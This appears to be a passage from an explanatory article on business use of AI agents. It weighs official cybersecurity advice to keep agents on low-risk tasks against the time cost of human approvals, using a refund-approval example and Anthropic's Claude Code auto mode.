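Until security practices and standards mature, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also say companies should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customers' orders and issues refunds arguably goes against that advice, even with a limit on each refund.

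Companies buy agents for efficiency, which frequent approvals can reduce. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with them, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic later reported that business customers using its automated check completed about 25% more proposed code changes. But those customers chose the feature, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

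The objection is stronger for a programming job with hundreds of steps than for refunds. If an unusual refund takes Priya five minutes by hand and 33 seconds to approve, the agent still saves her almost nine-tenths of that time. The delay mainly affects customers who write at night, because a request that arrives at 3 a.m. has to wait until she starts work.
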